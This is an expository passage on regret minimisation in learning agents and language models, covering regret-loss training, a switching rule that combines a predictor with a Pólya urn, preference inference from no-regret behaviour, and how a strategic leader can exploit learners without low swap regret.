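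Park and colleagues describe how a predictor could achieve low regret without anyone intending it. Suppose the training text contains incomplete records of how several options turned out, each followed by the option that was in fact best. A model that predicts this text well outputs each option with the probability that it is best given the record, which amounts to a random draw from the posterior. Under their assumptions, this is also the perturbed-leader method, so the Bayesian and regret descriptions both fit the model.

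### Training on regret itself

Developers can also train directly for low regret. Park and colleagues proposed doing this with a "regret loss". A program generates random losses, has the network choose in every round, computes its regret and adjusts the network to reduce it. Nobody has to supply the right answers. Small transformers trained this way had regret that grew more slowly than T on both sequences where GPT-4 failed.

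Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, study what such training produces in a very simple one-layer transformer. They find a stationary point, a setting of the network's parameters where the training signal is zero, at which the network runs Hedge with a learning rate roughly of order 1/√T. They also introduce a loss for swap regret. This loss has a stationary point at which the network reproduces Blum and Mansour's method, with a separate part of the network running each copy of Hedge.

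These theorems don't show that training ends at those points, and they cover a network far simpler than a language model. Park and Ozdaglar also report that models without such training still explore poorly and adapt badly when conditions change, but the tests they cite date from 2024 and 2025.

### Making a next-token predictor low-regret

Mohri and colleagues ask whether one system can predict well on familiar data and also have low regret on any data. A predictor uses the events so far to assign probabilities to the next one, and a decision maker uses those probabilities to choose an action. An adversary can anticipate and exploit any deterministic method of choosing, including always taking the best action under the prediction, however good the predictor is.

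She therefore has to soften her response. In a problem that lasts T rounds, she chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(√T × its expected payoff under the prediction). Whether this gives her low regret depends on the predictor. If the predictor gives rain a probability of 1/3 on each of 1,000 days, she is nearly certain to guess "dry" each day, and if it rains every day she is wrong almost every time.

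A Pólya urn is a predictor that works. The urn starts with one ball for each possible event and gains another ball of the matching kind after every event. The predicted probability of an event is its share of the balls. With two possible events, the urn gives the same forecasts as the earlier Bayesian who gave equal weight to every fixed chance of rain.

Under the urn's forecast, an action's expected payoff is roughly its average payoff so far. The softened response multiplies that average by √T, so in round t she is using Hedge with a learning rate of about √T/t. If T is 1,000 and wet days lead dry days by ten, she says "rain" with probability 0.96 after 100 days but 0.59 after 900. Over the 1,000 days, she makes at most 48 more errors in expectation than the better of "always say rain" and "always say dry", compared with a bound of 19 for Hedge with the best constant learning rate.

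Someone who already has a good predictor for familiar data doesn't have to give it up for the urn. Mohri and colleagues combine the two with a switching rule:

1. After each round, compute the average regret that softened responses to the original predictor would have had so far.
2. Do the same for the urn.
3. Use the original predictor until its average regret exceeds the urn's by more than a set margin, then use the urn for all later rounds.

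If the events come from the original predictor's distribution, softened responses to it rarely fall far behind a fixed action, so the rule rarely switches. With two actions, the margin can be chosen so that the rule changes the probability of any set of sequences by at most 2/T, which is 0.2 percentage points for 1,000 rounds. Total regret still grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. However, the margin has to be wide. At the end of 1,000 rounds it is about 0.35 per round, so the original predictor could cause about 350 more errors than the urn without triggering a switch. In a run of 100,000 rounds, the final margin is about 0.045.

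The rule also needs the whole record, while many language models can use only a limited number of past tokens, called the context window. Suppose a model forecasts each day's weather from the previous 500 days, and a fair coin decides the weather on each of the first 500 days. In one case, the next 500 days repeat the first 500 in order. In the other, they follow the same order but with rain and dry days swapped. Any 500 consecutive days look like fair coin tosses in both cases, so the model's input doesn't show which case applies, but the right forecasts for the second 500 days are opposite.

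A model that predicts the repeating case well is wrong on all of the last 500 days in the reversing case, so it is right on only about 250 days in all, while "always say rain" is right on 500. Mohri and colleagues prove that when the window is half as long as the record, there are predictors for which every replacement with the same window either changes the probability of some set of sequences by more than 1/24 or has regret above 1/24 a round on some sequence. A longer window solves this problem, since Δ extra tokens can bring average regret down to the order of 1/√Δ, up to logarithmic factors.

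They also show that a transformer needs only four more layers to approximate the switching rule. To test whether a network can learn the rule, they trained small three-layer transformers. One network learned from sequences of 1,024 bits, in which the chance of a one was 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. Another learned from urn sequences. The "robust" network learned from the first kind of sequence and from urn sequences on which the first network had high regret. Its training ignored the part of each urn sequence before the regret became high.

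The robust network's regret vanished or was negative on all eight test sources, including four whose probabilities drifted in cycles. On the original source its regret stayed at about −0.16 per bit, which is close to the best possible because a forecaster who knows the pattern gets 2/3 of bits right and a constant forecast gets 1/2. Its next-bit probabilities differed from the original network's by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.016 between two networks trained on the same data from different random starts and 0.153 for the urn network. The estimated difference in probability over whole sequences was much larger, at 0.76, but the two networks with the same training data also differed by 0.42. The experiment shows that the robust network copes with unfamiliar data, but it doesn't show that the network withstands an adversary, because none of the test sources responded to its choices.

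The Bayesian description therefore fits trained agents' predictions better than their choices. Two agents with the same predictor can have very different regret if one always takes the action it predicts is best and the other only takes better actions with higher probability. A developer who wants low regret has to design or train the agent for it.

### What depends on the choice of model

People who deal with a learning agent have to assume something about how it learns. Suppose a company designs drug trials and a regulator decides which drugs to approve. One third of drugs are good, and the regulator is a Bayesian who knows this. If the trial always reveals quality, she approves a third of all drugs. The company does better with a trial that recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug then has a ½ chance of being good, which is just enough for her to approve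 it, so she approves two thirds of all drugs. But if she thinks only 30% of drugs are good, a recommendation raises the probability only to 0.46, and she rejects everything. Camara and colleagues replace the assumed prior with calibrated forecasts from past drugs and choose a trial that allows for small mistakes by the regulator. If she knows no more than the company and has low counterfactual internal regret, the company also has low regret under some conditions on the problem.

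Assuming only that an agent is no-regret also limits what an observer can learn about its preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers cases such as a film service that watches a viewer who is still finding out what she likes. Under this assumption, the service can find her favourite by recommending whatever she chose last, and its total shortfall is at most 1 more than the bound on her regret. But no method can determine how much she likes everything else. A viewer who settles on thrillers may behave the same way whether she finds comedies almost as good or can't stand them.

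The service can learn more if it assumes that, once she knows how much she values each kind of film, she chooses each with probability proportional to e^(its value to her). If she watches thrillers 80% of the time and comedies 15%, the service infers that their values differ by ln(80/15), or 1.67. But this assumption can mislead the service if she is a no-regret learner. Suppose she watches 10 comedies among her first 1,000 films and 20 among her first 10,000, and the rest are thrillers. The service's estimate of the difference rises from 4.6 to 6.2, although her taste hasn't changed.

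An observer who assumes only that an agent has low regret doesn't need to know the agent's beliefs. Hartline describes a method by Nekipelov and colleagues for estimating how much bidders in repeated auctions value the items. Suppose a bidder wins 40% of auctions and pays 0.20 per auction on average. A fixed higher bid would have won 60% and cost 0.38 per auction, and a fixed lower bid would have won 20% and cost 0.06. If she has no regret, a win must be worth between 0.70 and 0.90 to her. If her regret could be as high as 0.02 per auction, the range widens to between 0.60 and 1.00.

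A strategic partner, called the leader, can exploit some no-regret learners. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares the leader's earnings with his Stackelberg value, the most he could earn by committing to fixed probabilities for his actions and letting the learner respond as well as she can. Under mild conditions, he can earn almost that much per round against any no-regret learner. Against some, he can earn far more in certain games. The table is based on the paper's example and lists the leader's payoff first.

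| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg value here is 0. He wants the follower to play Right while he plays Down, but if he commits to Down more than half the time, she plays Middle and he loses 2.

The leader plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. A learner who follows the action with the best record plays Left for the first 550 rounds and Right for the last 450, which earns him 900. Her total is 0, and no single action would have given her more, so she has no regret. Her swap regret is 450, because Middle would have given her 1 in each round when she played Right. If she uses Hedge with its recommended learning rate, she shifts more gradually, and the leader earns about 570.

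A Bayesian would not necessarily do better. If she assumes that the leader plays Up with some fixed but unknown probability, she makes almost the same moves as the learner who follows the best record. To do better, she would need to consider that he might change his strategy partway through.

Low swap regret protects the learner without such a hypothesis. Deng and colleagues prove that the leader then cannot average more than his Stackelberg value in the long run. In Blum and Mansour's method, the copy of Hedge for Right learns mainly from rounds when she tends to play Right. Middle has the higher payoff in those rounds, so that copy soon shifts to Middle. Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection if she has only two actions or if the two players' payoffs always add to the same amount.

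The leader in this example knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies a leader who must learn how to steer the learner as he plays. If he knows only that she uses a no-regret algorithm, he cannot always steer her even to the Stackelberg outcome, but he can if he knows enough about her algorithm. If the learner is an AI agent with public weights, he can learn much of what he needs by practising on copies.
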